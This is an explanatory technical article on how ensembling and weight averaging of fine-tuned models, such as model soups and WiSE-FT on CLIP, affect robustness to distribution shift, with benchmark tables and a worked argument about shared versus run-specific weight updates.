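# Why averaging fine-tuned models and ensembling them improves robustness to distribution shift

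## Distribution shift and two ways of combining models

Ensembling and weight averaging both combine several machine learning models trained for the same task into one predictor. Ensembling averages the models' outputs, while weight averaging produces a single new model by averaging their parameters. Both often raise accuracy slightly on data similar to the training data. They also tend to help on data unlike the training data, which is harder to explain because averaging doesn't use any of that data.

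### Training, fine-tuning and shift

A neural network is a function $f(x, \theta)$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The weights $\theta$ are the function's adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on labelled examples. It is now commonly done in two stages. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large, general collection of data, and fine-tuning continues from those weights on a smaller collection for one task. Many of the experiments below use CLIP, an image model pretrained on pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP can label a picture "zero-shot", meaning without any fine-tuning, by finding which caption of the form "a photo of a cow" best matches it.

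Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In-distribution accuracy is the share of right answers on new examples from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on examples from a different one. The gap between them can be wide. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from ten automatic cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from those ten sites and 41% on pictures from nine other sites in the same region. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, so the background cannot be the only cause of the gap.

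Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy in distribution while lowering it out of distribution. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with CLIP. Fine-tuning only the last layer raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

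### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how this can happen. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reduce its training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Arjovsky and colleagues did not train this classifier, but Beery and colleagues found a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. It labeled a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "Beach" but not "Cow".

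An environment, or domain, is a source or condition of data collection with its own regularities, such as a particular country, a particular camera, or the use of sketches rather than photographs. For example, 80% of cow pictures might show grass in one country and 90% in another. An invariant feature is a property of the input that has the same relation to the correct label in every environment. This means that $p_e(y \mid z)$, the probability of label $y$ given feature $z$ in environment $e$, does not depend on $e$. For cows, the shape of the animal is the obvious candidate. A spurious feature, such as grass, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. There can be many spurious features at once. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives fur as another example. If every camel in the training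 set has brown fur, then brown fur also predicts "camel" in that set.

Methods that search for invariant features rely on the link between a spurious feature and the label varying across training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, explicitly assumes that spurious correlations differ across these environments while the relations that matter for the task stay fixed. If cows appeared on grass in the same proportion in every training environment, grass would look as stable as shape, and comparing the environments could not separate the two.

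### Two kinds of shift

In a diversity shift, new kinds of input appear while the right answer for a given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows and camels might have to label pencil sketches of them. In a correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. This would happen if the training photographs showed cows on grass and camels on sand, but the model was then used in a region where the cows stand on sand and the camels graze on grass. Both backgrounds are familiar, but a model that relies on them would now choose the wrong animal.

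Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, introduced the pair of terms and gave each a number. They look only at features $z$ that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in testing:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Here $S$ is the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, and $T$ is the set that occur in both. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. If all the training images are photographs and all the test images are sketches, the first quantity is 1. Suppose instead that each set has as many cows as camels, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand in training, and every cow on sand and every camel on grass in the test set. Then the first quantity is 0 and the second is 1.

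Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a looser version that compares whole inputs instead of features. Diversity shift then means that $p(x)$ changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, and correlation shift means that $p(y \mid x)$ changes, also called concept shift. The two versions can classify the same shift differently. A cow on sand is still a cow, so the whole image determines the label as reliably as before. The reversed test set is therefore a diversity shift under the whole-input definition but a correlation shift under the feature definition. The difference matters because some theories of averaging predict a gain under one kind of shift and no gain under the other.

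### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Take $M$ models with the same architecture and weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$. A prediction ensemble runs every model and averages the outputs:

$$f_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x, \theta_m)$$

A weight average takes the mean of the weights first and runs one model:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = f\!\left(x,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m\right)$$

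Both methods require the same training, since each combines $M$ trained models. When running, however, an ensemble of ten models needs about ten times the memory and computation of a single model for every input, while a weight average of ten needs no more than a single model.

For a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. If $f(x, \theta) = \theta \cdot x$, then the mean of the outputs $\theta_m \cdot x$ equals the mean of the weights $\theta_m$ multiplied by $x$. Wortsman and colleagues point out that the same holds for a large network if fine-tuning changes only its last, linear layer.

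The condition is that the output be linear in the weights, and deep networks violate it because they multiply weights from one layer by weights from the next. The toy network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$, with weights $a$ and $b$, shows the problem. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ both compute $f(x) = x$, so their prediction ensemble does too. But averaging their weights gives $a = b = 0$, and that network outputs zero for every input.

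The ensemble and the weight average nearly agree when the weights are close together. With $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = 1.2$, the ensemble computes $1.22x$ and the weight average $1.21x$. More generally, if we expand each $f(x, \theta_m)$ around the mean weights and average the results, the first-order terms cancel because the deviations $\theta_m - \bar\theta$ sum to zero. The difference between the two methods is therefore second-order. Ramé and colleagues state this as $f_{\text{avg}}(x) = f_{\text{ens}}(x) + O(\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any member from the mean. Fine-tuned models are not always that close together. In practice, whether their average works depends on linear mode connectivity, the property that accuracy does not drop along the straight line between two sets of weights.

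Four members of the family come up repeatedly:

- **Deep ensembles** are prediction ensembles of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave each network the full dataset in its own random order, averaged the predicted probabilities and recommended five networks as a default.
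- **Averaging along one training run** takes the mean of the weights at several points of a single run. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Its best-known form in deep learning, stochastic weight averaging, comes from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) and adds almost nothing to the cost of training.
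- **Model soups** are weight averages of models fine-tuned from one pretrained model in separate runs, for instance with different learning rates. The name is from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*.
- **Interpolation with the pretrained model** mixes the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues call it WiSE-FT and suggest $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the application.

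### Two test beds

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two sets of image benchmarks. In the first, researchers fine-tune a model on ImageNet and test it, without further training, on five variants of ImageNet. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the variants too. Wortsman and colleagues therefore also measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a variant beyond what is expected from its ImageNet accuracy alone.

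The second is DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Each dataset contains several environments. The experimenter trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each environment has been left out once. In PACS, for example, one split uses art, cartoons and photographs for training and sketches for testing.

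The table lists the test sets and Ye and colleagues' estimates of the two shifts. A dash means they gave no estimate.

| Test set | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A fresh reproduction of the ImageNet test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 200 classes | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural images that a standard network got wrong, 200 classes | 0.02 | 0.06 |
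| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches instead of photographs | – | – |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | – | – |
| PACS (DomainBed) | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home (DomainBed) | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (DomainBed) | Four of the wildlife camera sites | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet (DomainBed) | Six styles, from clip art to quick drawings | 0.43 | 0.08 |
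| VLCS (DomainBed) | Four collections of photographs | – | – |
| Rotated MNIST (DomainBed) | Handwritten digits at six angles | – | – |
| Colored MNIST (DomainBed) | The link between a digit's colour and its label | 0.00 | 0.55 |

These estimates are rough. Ye and colleagues trained a network to guess which environment an example came from, then compared the distributions of the features it extracted. For one medical dataset outside the table, the method gave a diversity shift of 1.07, with an error of 0.80, although the maximum possible value is 1. It also rated ImageNet-R mostly as correlation shift, although a collection of paintings and sculptures looks like a clear case of diversity shift. The estimates separate PACS and Terra Incognita from Colored MNIST much more clearly.

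Colored MNIST is artificial and the harshest of the twelve. Its digits come in two colours, and the shape of the digit agrees with the label only about 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in two of the environments, but the colours are swapped in the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training reached 30% accuracy on that third environment, where random guessing between the two labels would get about 50%. This was even after they chose the training settings using data from the hidden environment, which DomainBed treats as an optimistic "oracle" and not as a fair test. The usual practice is to choose settings on held-back data from the training environments.

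DomainBed also set the baseline that averaging had to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and reported that none of eight methods designed for unfamiliar environments, including Invariant Risk Minimization, beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

One proposed explanation for why averaging improves robustness is that it shrinks whatever each model learned only from its own run or environment, since this differs from model to model, and keeps what all the models learned at full strength. This requires no search for invariant features and no access to the hidden environment. If the shared part is mostly the shape of the animal and the rest is mostly grass and sand, the average will be better at recognizing a cow on a beach.

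## How much ensembles and averaged models gain under distribution shift

### Deep ensembles on corrupted images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles mainly to get trustworthy probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Single neural networks tend to be overconfident.

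They also tried bagging, an older method that trains each member on a random resample of the data, and found that it made their ensembles worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so each network has less to learn from. Different starting weights and data orders already made the networks disagree enough. Without bagging, the members all see the same data, so any differences between them come from their training runs.

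In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles of ten networks under increasing shift. They trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including several kinds of blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives median scores over all the distorted test sets. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

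| Distorted test images | Score | Single network | Single network, recalibrated | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet | Calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |

The ensembles also had the highest accuracy under shift. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the gain, and larger ones, up to 50, added a little more.

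Temperature scaling recalibrates a network's confidence using held-out data from the training distribution. This works well when the shift is small, but the ensemble was better calibrated on the harder CIFAR-10 distortions. There, the upper-quartile calibration error was 0.288 for the plain network, 0.180 for the recalibrated network and 0.110 for the ensemble.

Ensembles did not do best in every test. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights had better Brier scores under heavy shift. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, a single network with dropout (randomly switching off units) overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once Ovadia and colleagues had scrambled more than 60% of the category values. Ensembles can also still be badly overconfident. In a test that mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, the ensemble did best, but fewer than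 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Seventy-two fine-tuned models in one soup

The main evidence on natural shifts, as opposed to artificial ones such as blur and noise, comes from the model soup experiments of Wortsman and colleagues. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, each time randomly choosing settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the distortion of training images. They then averaged the weights of the resulting models in two main ways, instead of following the usual practice of keeping only the model with the best accuracy on held-out data.

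The uniform soup is the plain mean of all 72 models. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-back images, here about 2% of the ImageNet training set.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it there only if accuracy on the held-back images doesn't fall.
4. Repeat step 3 down the list.

The greedy soup can't be worse than the best single model on the held-out images, since it starts from that model. In this experiment it kept five of the 72 models. Neither recipe uses any shifted data.

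The next table compares the soups with prediction ensembles, which average the same models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities. The greedy ensemble uses the same kind of selection procedure as the greedy soup. The last column is the average over the five ImageNet variants.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
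| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The uniform soup is 0.41 points worse than the best single model on ImageNet and 3.62 points better under shift. It includes some poor models that the greedy recipe would reject, and they lowered its accuracy on ImageNet but apparently not under shift. The greedy ensemble is at the other extreme, with the best ImageNet accuracy in the table and the smallest gain under shift of the four combinations. Choosing members for their ImageNet accuracy seems to have reduced robustness somewhat in both the soups and the ensembles. When Wortsman and colleagues combined random pairs of models, ensembles were often slightly more accurate on ImageNet and soups were often slightly more accurate under shift.

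The two single models in the table differ by half a point on ImageNet but by almost four points under shift. A model chosen for its accuracy on ordinary data may therefore be a lucky or unlucky choice for shifted data, and some of a soup's gain could come merely from avoiding an unlucky one.

For two larger models, a soup did about as well under shift as the best single fine-tuned model, without anyone having to know which model that was. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G, an image model pretrained on a Google collection of about three billion images, 58 times. The greedy soup kept 14 of the resulting models and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. It beat the single model with the best accuracy on held-back data by 0.22 points on ImageNet and by 0.64 points under shift. Even when the single model was chosen for having the best average on the shifted test sets themselves,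 the soup was 0.34 points ahead. With BASIC-L, a model similar to CLIP, the soup beat the model chosen on held-back data by 0.77 points under shift but was 0.14 points behind the best of the 20 single models.

Soups can also combine models fine-tuned on different datasets. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the original CLIP model with versions fine-tuned on six datasets, including textures, food and cars. They tested the soups on 100 classes of small photographs from CIFAR-100, which none of the models had trained on. The best soup was 6.4 points more accurate than CLIP, and accuracy varied substantially with the choice of datasets.

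Soups helped less when the starting model was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less diverse dataset than CLIP's. On four text classification tasks, the greedy soup improved the language model BERT by 0.7 points on one and 0.5 on another, but did not improve it on the other two. Soups did not improve calibration, even when the corresponding ensemble did, so we should not expect weight averages to produce the large reductions in calibration error that Ovadia and colleagues found.

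### Mixing the pretrained model back in

Wortsman and colleagues tested WiSE-FT, which mixes pretrained and fine-tuned weights, on a large CLIP model. Fine-tuning all its layers raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy under distribution shift from 73.4% to 68.6%. An equal average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, higher than either original model on both measures.

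The next table shows results for a smaller version of CLIP at points along the line between the pretrained model ($\alpha = 0$) and the fine-tuned one ($\alpha = 1$).

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| 1.0 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

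Both columns rise and then fall. Accuracy under shift peaks at $\alpha = 0.4$, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at around 0.7. The best $\alpha$ also depends on the kind of shift. It is 0.7 for ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduces the original test set, and between 0.25 and 0.3 for ImageNet-A, which consists of images that a standard network got wrong. Nobody can tune $\alpha$ on data they don't have, but the curve is fairly flat in the middle. For both CLIP models, $\alpha = 0.5$ came within about half a point of the best average accuracy under shift.

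Wortsman and colleagues repeated the test on six other shifts. The halfway model beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on satellite images from later years, 6.2 points on pictures from new wildlife cameras, and about 2 points on each of two remakes of the CIFAR-10 test set. On two collections of video frames, where a classifier must label every frame in a run of similar frames correctly, the gains were 9.0 and 23.2 points. Accuracy on the original distributions fell by at most 0.3 points. Averaging helped on the satellite and wildlife tasks even though the pretrained model was less than 30% accurate on them.

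WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Ordinary fine-tuning with two learning rates gave models that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. No single setting that Wortsman and colleagues varied, including a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, did better than the best WiSE-FT curve. The only other method that matched that curve was a running average of the weights during fine-tuning.

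A mixture of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can be better than both because it tends to follow whichever model suits the data better. The evidence is clearest when fine-tuning changed only the last layer, because the mixture is then exactly a prediction ensemble. The two models often disagree, and the mixture tends to follow the more confident one. On ImageNet, that is usually the fine-tuned model. On four of the five ImageNet variants, all except ImageNet-V2, the mixture followed the pretrained model more often than the fine-tuned one when they disagreed. This cannot fully explain the gains when all layers are fine-tuned, since Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT also gets some images right that both models get wrong.

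Moving the weights back toward the pretrained model, as WiSE-FT does, and averaging several fine-tuned models, as soups do, each add some robustness. In the later soup experiments, both the uniform and the greedy soup did better than any point on the line between the pretrained model and a single fine-tuned model. Mixing the pretrained weights into the soup raised accuracy under shift further.

### Is the gain special to shift?

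A model that becomes more accurate in general will usually become more accurate on shifted data too. If that were all that happened, there would be nothing about shift to explain. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two effects:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

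Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}$ are a model's accuracies on the ordinary and the shifted test set, and the baseline $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected for a given $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$. Taori and colleagues obtained $\beta$ by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models on rescaled axes. $\rho$ is zero for a model on the line and positive for one above it.

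A method can raise effective robustness, $\rho$, by making a model worse on ordinary data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to fool them) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the training lowered a standard network's shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

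Across 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more diverse data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and even that didn't always work. Performance on artificial distortions poorly predicted performance on natural shifts, which is a reason to be cautious about the results with blurred and noisy images.

Models' accuracy under distribution shift often closely tracks their ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on a range of shifts. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a straight line relating the two accuracies on rescaled axes explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it. But on microscope images of tumours from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about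 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. On wildlife-camera pictures, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined where ensembles fall on such plots. They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and of three architectures on ImageNet, and formed ensembles of four copies. The ensembles were more accurate than their members under shift, but they fell on the same line as single models. Separate lines fitted to the ensembles and to the single models had coefficients within 1% of each other. The same pattern held for the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different architectures, which should disagree more, did no better.

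Part of their argument is an identity. If $B$ is the Brier score, then for every input $x$ with label $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B\big(f(x,\theta_m), y\big) - B\big(f_{\text{ens}}(x), y\big) = \text{Var}_m\big[f(x,\theta_m)\big]$$

where the right-hand side is the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, summed over the labels. An ensemble that averages probabilities therefore always beats its average member on this score, by exactly the amount that the members disagree. The identity holds for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so by itself it gives no special protection against shift. Members do disagree more on shifted images, and one might expect an extra gain from that. But Abe and colleagues found that disagreement rises there because each member is less certain. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same in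 distribution and out of it.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that matched its Brier score. The two improved on the small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues saw no improvement under medium or strong distortion when they doubled the width of a single network, but they did not choose the wider network to match an ensemble's performance. Together, the results suggest that a single network can match an ensemble under shift, but that adding width alone may not be enough.

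The soup and WiSE-FT results don't fit this pattern. Take the uniform soup and the best single model from the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models. Whatever the baseline is, the difference in their effective robustness is

$$\rho_{\text{soup}} - \rho_{\text{best}} = (51.45 - 47.83) + \big[\beta(80.38) - \beta(79.97)\big]$$

If $\beta$ rises with ordinary accuracy, the bracket is positive and the difference is more than 3.62 points. The comparison is simpler for WiSE-FT, because the smaller CLIP model has the same ImageNet accuracy, 82.1%, at $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. Its accuracy under shift is 62.6% at $\alpha = 0.55$ and 56.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$, and higher ordinary accuracy can't explain that six-point difference.

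Whether averaging gives extra robustness more likely depends on which models are averaged than on whether their weights or their predictions are averaged. In the soup table, the plain ensemble is 0.71 points behind the greedy ensemble on ImageNet but 1.33 points ahead of it under shift, so prediction ensembles of these models, like weight averages, don't follow a single rising line. Abe and colleagues worked mainly with networks trained on the target dataset alone, which already lie on the common line. CLIP starts far above that line because of its broad pretraining, and fine-tuning pulls it down by an amount that varies a lot from run to run. Much of the extra robustness of soups and WiSE-FT may therefore be robustness that CLIP already had and that a single fine-tuned model partly loses. The gain is still useful, but a comparison with fine-tuned models alone can make averaging look better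 than it is.

### Results from 2026

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) includes the missing comparison. It benchmarks several ways of combining a pretrained CLIP model with two public versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column averages ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, so it isn't comparable with the five-set averages above.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
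|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.34 | 47.24 |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 78.20 | 41.29 |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 78.40 | 41.86 |
| Soup of the two runs | 78.97 | 43.58 |
| Model Stock | 79.67 | 48.85 |
| Barycentric search, guided by ImageNet | 79.46 | 47.49 |

The soup beats both of its members on both measures, as in Wortsman and colleagues' 2022 results. But it is still 3.66 points less accurate under shift than the pretrained model. Averaging two runs recovered only about a third of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost, though two is a small number for a soup, and Wortsman and colleagues had up to 72. The soup did beat the pretrained model on sketches, where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy only slightly.

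Model Stock, a more recent method, also mixes the pretrained weights with the average of the fine-tuned models, layer by layer, in proportions calculated from the geometry of the weights. With the same three models, it scored 5.27 points higher than the soup under shift and slightly higher on ImageNet. Buades and Lisani's own method tries steps toward and away from the pretrained weights and keeps those that raise accuracy on held-back images. When those images came from ImageNet, its results fell between those of the soup and Model Stock. They report larger gains under shift when the search used 20% of a shifted test set instead, but that is an easier problem, since the other methods use no shifted data. For someone with only a few fine-tuned models, moving partway back to the pretrained weights now looks like a better choice than a plain soup.

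Wortsman and colleagues (2022) measured the angle between the fine-tuning updates of pairs of models and found that pairs with a wider angle gained more from averaging. Using different training settings allowed wider angles. Models that differ only in their random seed may gain little. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports such a case for a model that reads an input once and returns a decision. Averaging two seeds of the same recipe raised accuracy by 0.4 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.9), and averaging four raised it by 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3). Averaging did not lower accuracy, and one model could replace four, but the improvement was not measurable with 743 test items.

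Results for language models are mixed, and most of the newer ones concern task accuracy more than robustness to shift. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) studies unlearning, in which developers train a language model to lose specific knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Ordinary soups were less effective there than in standard training, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between what unlearning trains for and what the tests measure. The greedy recipe often kept one or two fewer models than a competing recipe that accounts for each model's performance, because fewer of the plain averages improved on their members.

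*Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) has the sharpest contrast between averaging different kinds of runs. It trains a vision-language model to track changing situations in videos. The original model scored 34.74% on the paper's benchmark, and one training run raised this to 36.48%. Averaging two runs trained on different aspects of the situation gave 37.12% in one version and 37.44% in another. Averaging five runs of one recipe that differed only in their seeds gave 34.65%, slightly below the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging simply removes what is peculiar to each run, because the average of five seeds should then have scored at least as well as a single run. Either the runs had little random error to remove, or the plain average also destroyed something they had in common.

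## The argument that environment-specific parts cancel

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) state the explanation as two hypotheses about averaging the weights of language models. The first is that averaging preserves what the models share. The second is that it tends to remove what they don't share, if that is independent from model to model. They also propose that on any test of a skill, the averaged model should score between its worst and best members. This bound is too loose to predict forgetting, because if one model has a skill and the other lacks it, almost any score satisfies it. The bound also fails for the equal mix of pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP weights in the previous section, which outperformed both original models.

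Deriving definite predictions from this argument requires four premises. Let $\tau_e = \theta_e - \theta_0$ be the fine-tuning update of model $e$, where $\theta_e$ is its fine-tuned weights and $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights.

1. Each update is the sum of a shared component $s$, the same for every model, and a component $u_e$ specific to that model's run or environment, so $\tau_e = s + u_e$.
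2. The $u_e$ are unrelated to one another.
3. In the region between the models, the network's output responds roughly linearly to its weights.
4. The shared component is what stays valid under distribution shift, and the $u_e$ are what does not.

If all four conditions hold, averaging leaves $s$ unchanged and shrinks the rest, so the average relies more on valid features than the individual models do.

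Premise 1 is empty unless we define $s$ carefully. Any set of updates has a mean, and the deviations from that mean sum to zero. If $s$ were the mean of the updates we happen to have and the $u_e$ were the deviations from it, averaging would remove the $u_e$ completely, whatever the models had learned. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, define the centre of a set of fine-tuned models as the limit of their average as the number of models grows. We can similarly define $s$ as the mean update over all the runs or environments that might have occurred. Premise 1 is then true by definition, and the argument depends on the other three premises.

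By this definition, a feature can be partly shared. If half of all possible runs learn to use fur colour, $s$ contains fur colour at half strength. In practice, even updates from similar datasets rarely align perfectly, so *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), which extracts the directions that several updates have in common, relaxes the theoretical threshold for counting a direction as shared.

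### Four models worked through

The average of $M$ updates is

$$\bar\tau = s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M} u_e$$

Suppose that $s$ and every $u_e$ have length 1, that the $u_e$ are at right angles to one another, and that $M = 4$. The shared part is the same in all four updates, so it keeps length 1. Each $u_e$ enters with a weight of one quarter and shrinks to 0.25. The four shrunken pieces point in different directions, so their combined length is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.5$ and not 1. In general,

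$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_e u_e\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_e \|u_e\|^2 + \sum_{e \neq f} u_e \cdot u_f\Big)$$

and when the inner products $u_e \cdot u_f$ are all zero, the remainder has length $1/\sqrt{M}$.

| Models averaged | Shared part | Each model's own part | Combined remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

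It takes four models to make the shared part twice as long as the remainder, and a hundred to make it ten times as long. If the $u_e$ have positive inner products, the remainder is longer, and part of it doesn't shrink as we add models.

If $s$ is also at right angles to the $u_e$, the angle between two updates depends on the size of the shared part relative to the specific parts. Its cosine is $\|s\|^2 / (\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2)$, where $\|u\|$ is the common length of the $u_e$. Here the cosine is one half, so the angle is 60 degrees. A wider angle means that more of each update is specific to its model, so averaging can remove more. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding that pairs of models at a wider angle gained more from averaging.

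### Cancelling as against diluting

In the strict sense, two effects cancel when they sum to zero. Suppose one model learned from a region where cows stand on grass, and another from a region where camels do. If grass adds 1 to the score for "cow" in one model and subtracts 1 in the other, it has no effect on the average score. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) describes pooled datasets in these terms, since their different biases can "cancel each other out".

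Strict cancelling requires opposed environments, and many models can't all be strongly opposed to one another. If $M$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise inner product, it can't be lower than $-1/(M-1)$, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. The limit is −1 for two models, which can therefore be exact opposites, but about −0.11 for ten.

Averaging $M$ models usually dilutes each model's own part, shrinking it to $1/M$ of its size without removing it. In a space with a hundred million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so unrelated components are almost exactly at right angles and can't cancel. For example, the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which contains half of each.

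Dilution can nevertheless eliminate a feature's effect on the answer if the feature becomes too weak to outweigh the others. In a picture of a cow on sand, for example, the animal's shape might add 1 to the score for "cow" in all four models, while in one of them the sand also subtracts 1.5. That model's total is −0.5, so it misclassifies the cow as a camel. In the averaged model the sand subtracts only 0.375, so the total is 0.625 and the answer is "cow". But the sand feature is still in the weights, and if the cow is half hidden and its shape adds only 0.2, the averaged model gets the picture wrong. Zaman and colleagues suggest that forgetting may happen abruptly, at a threshold like this one, rather than gradually. An accuracy test could then show complete forgetting while a quarter of the feature's strength remained.

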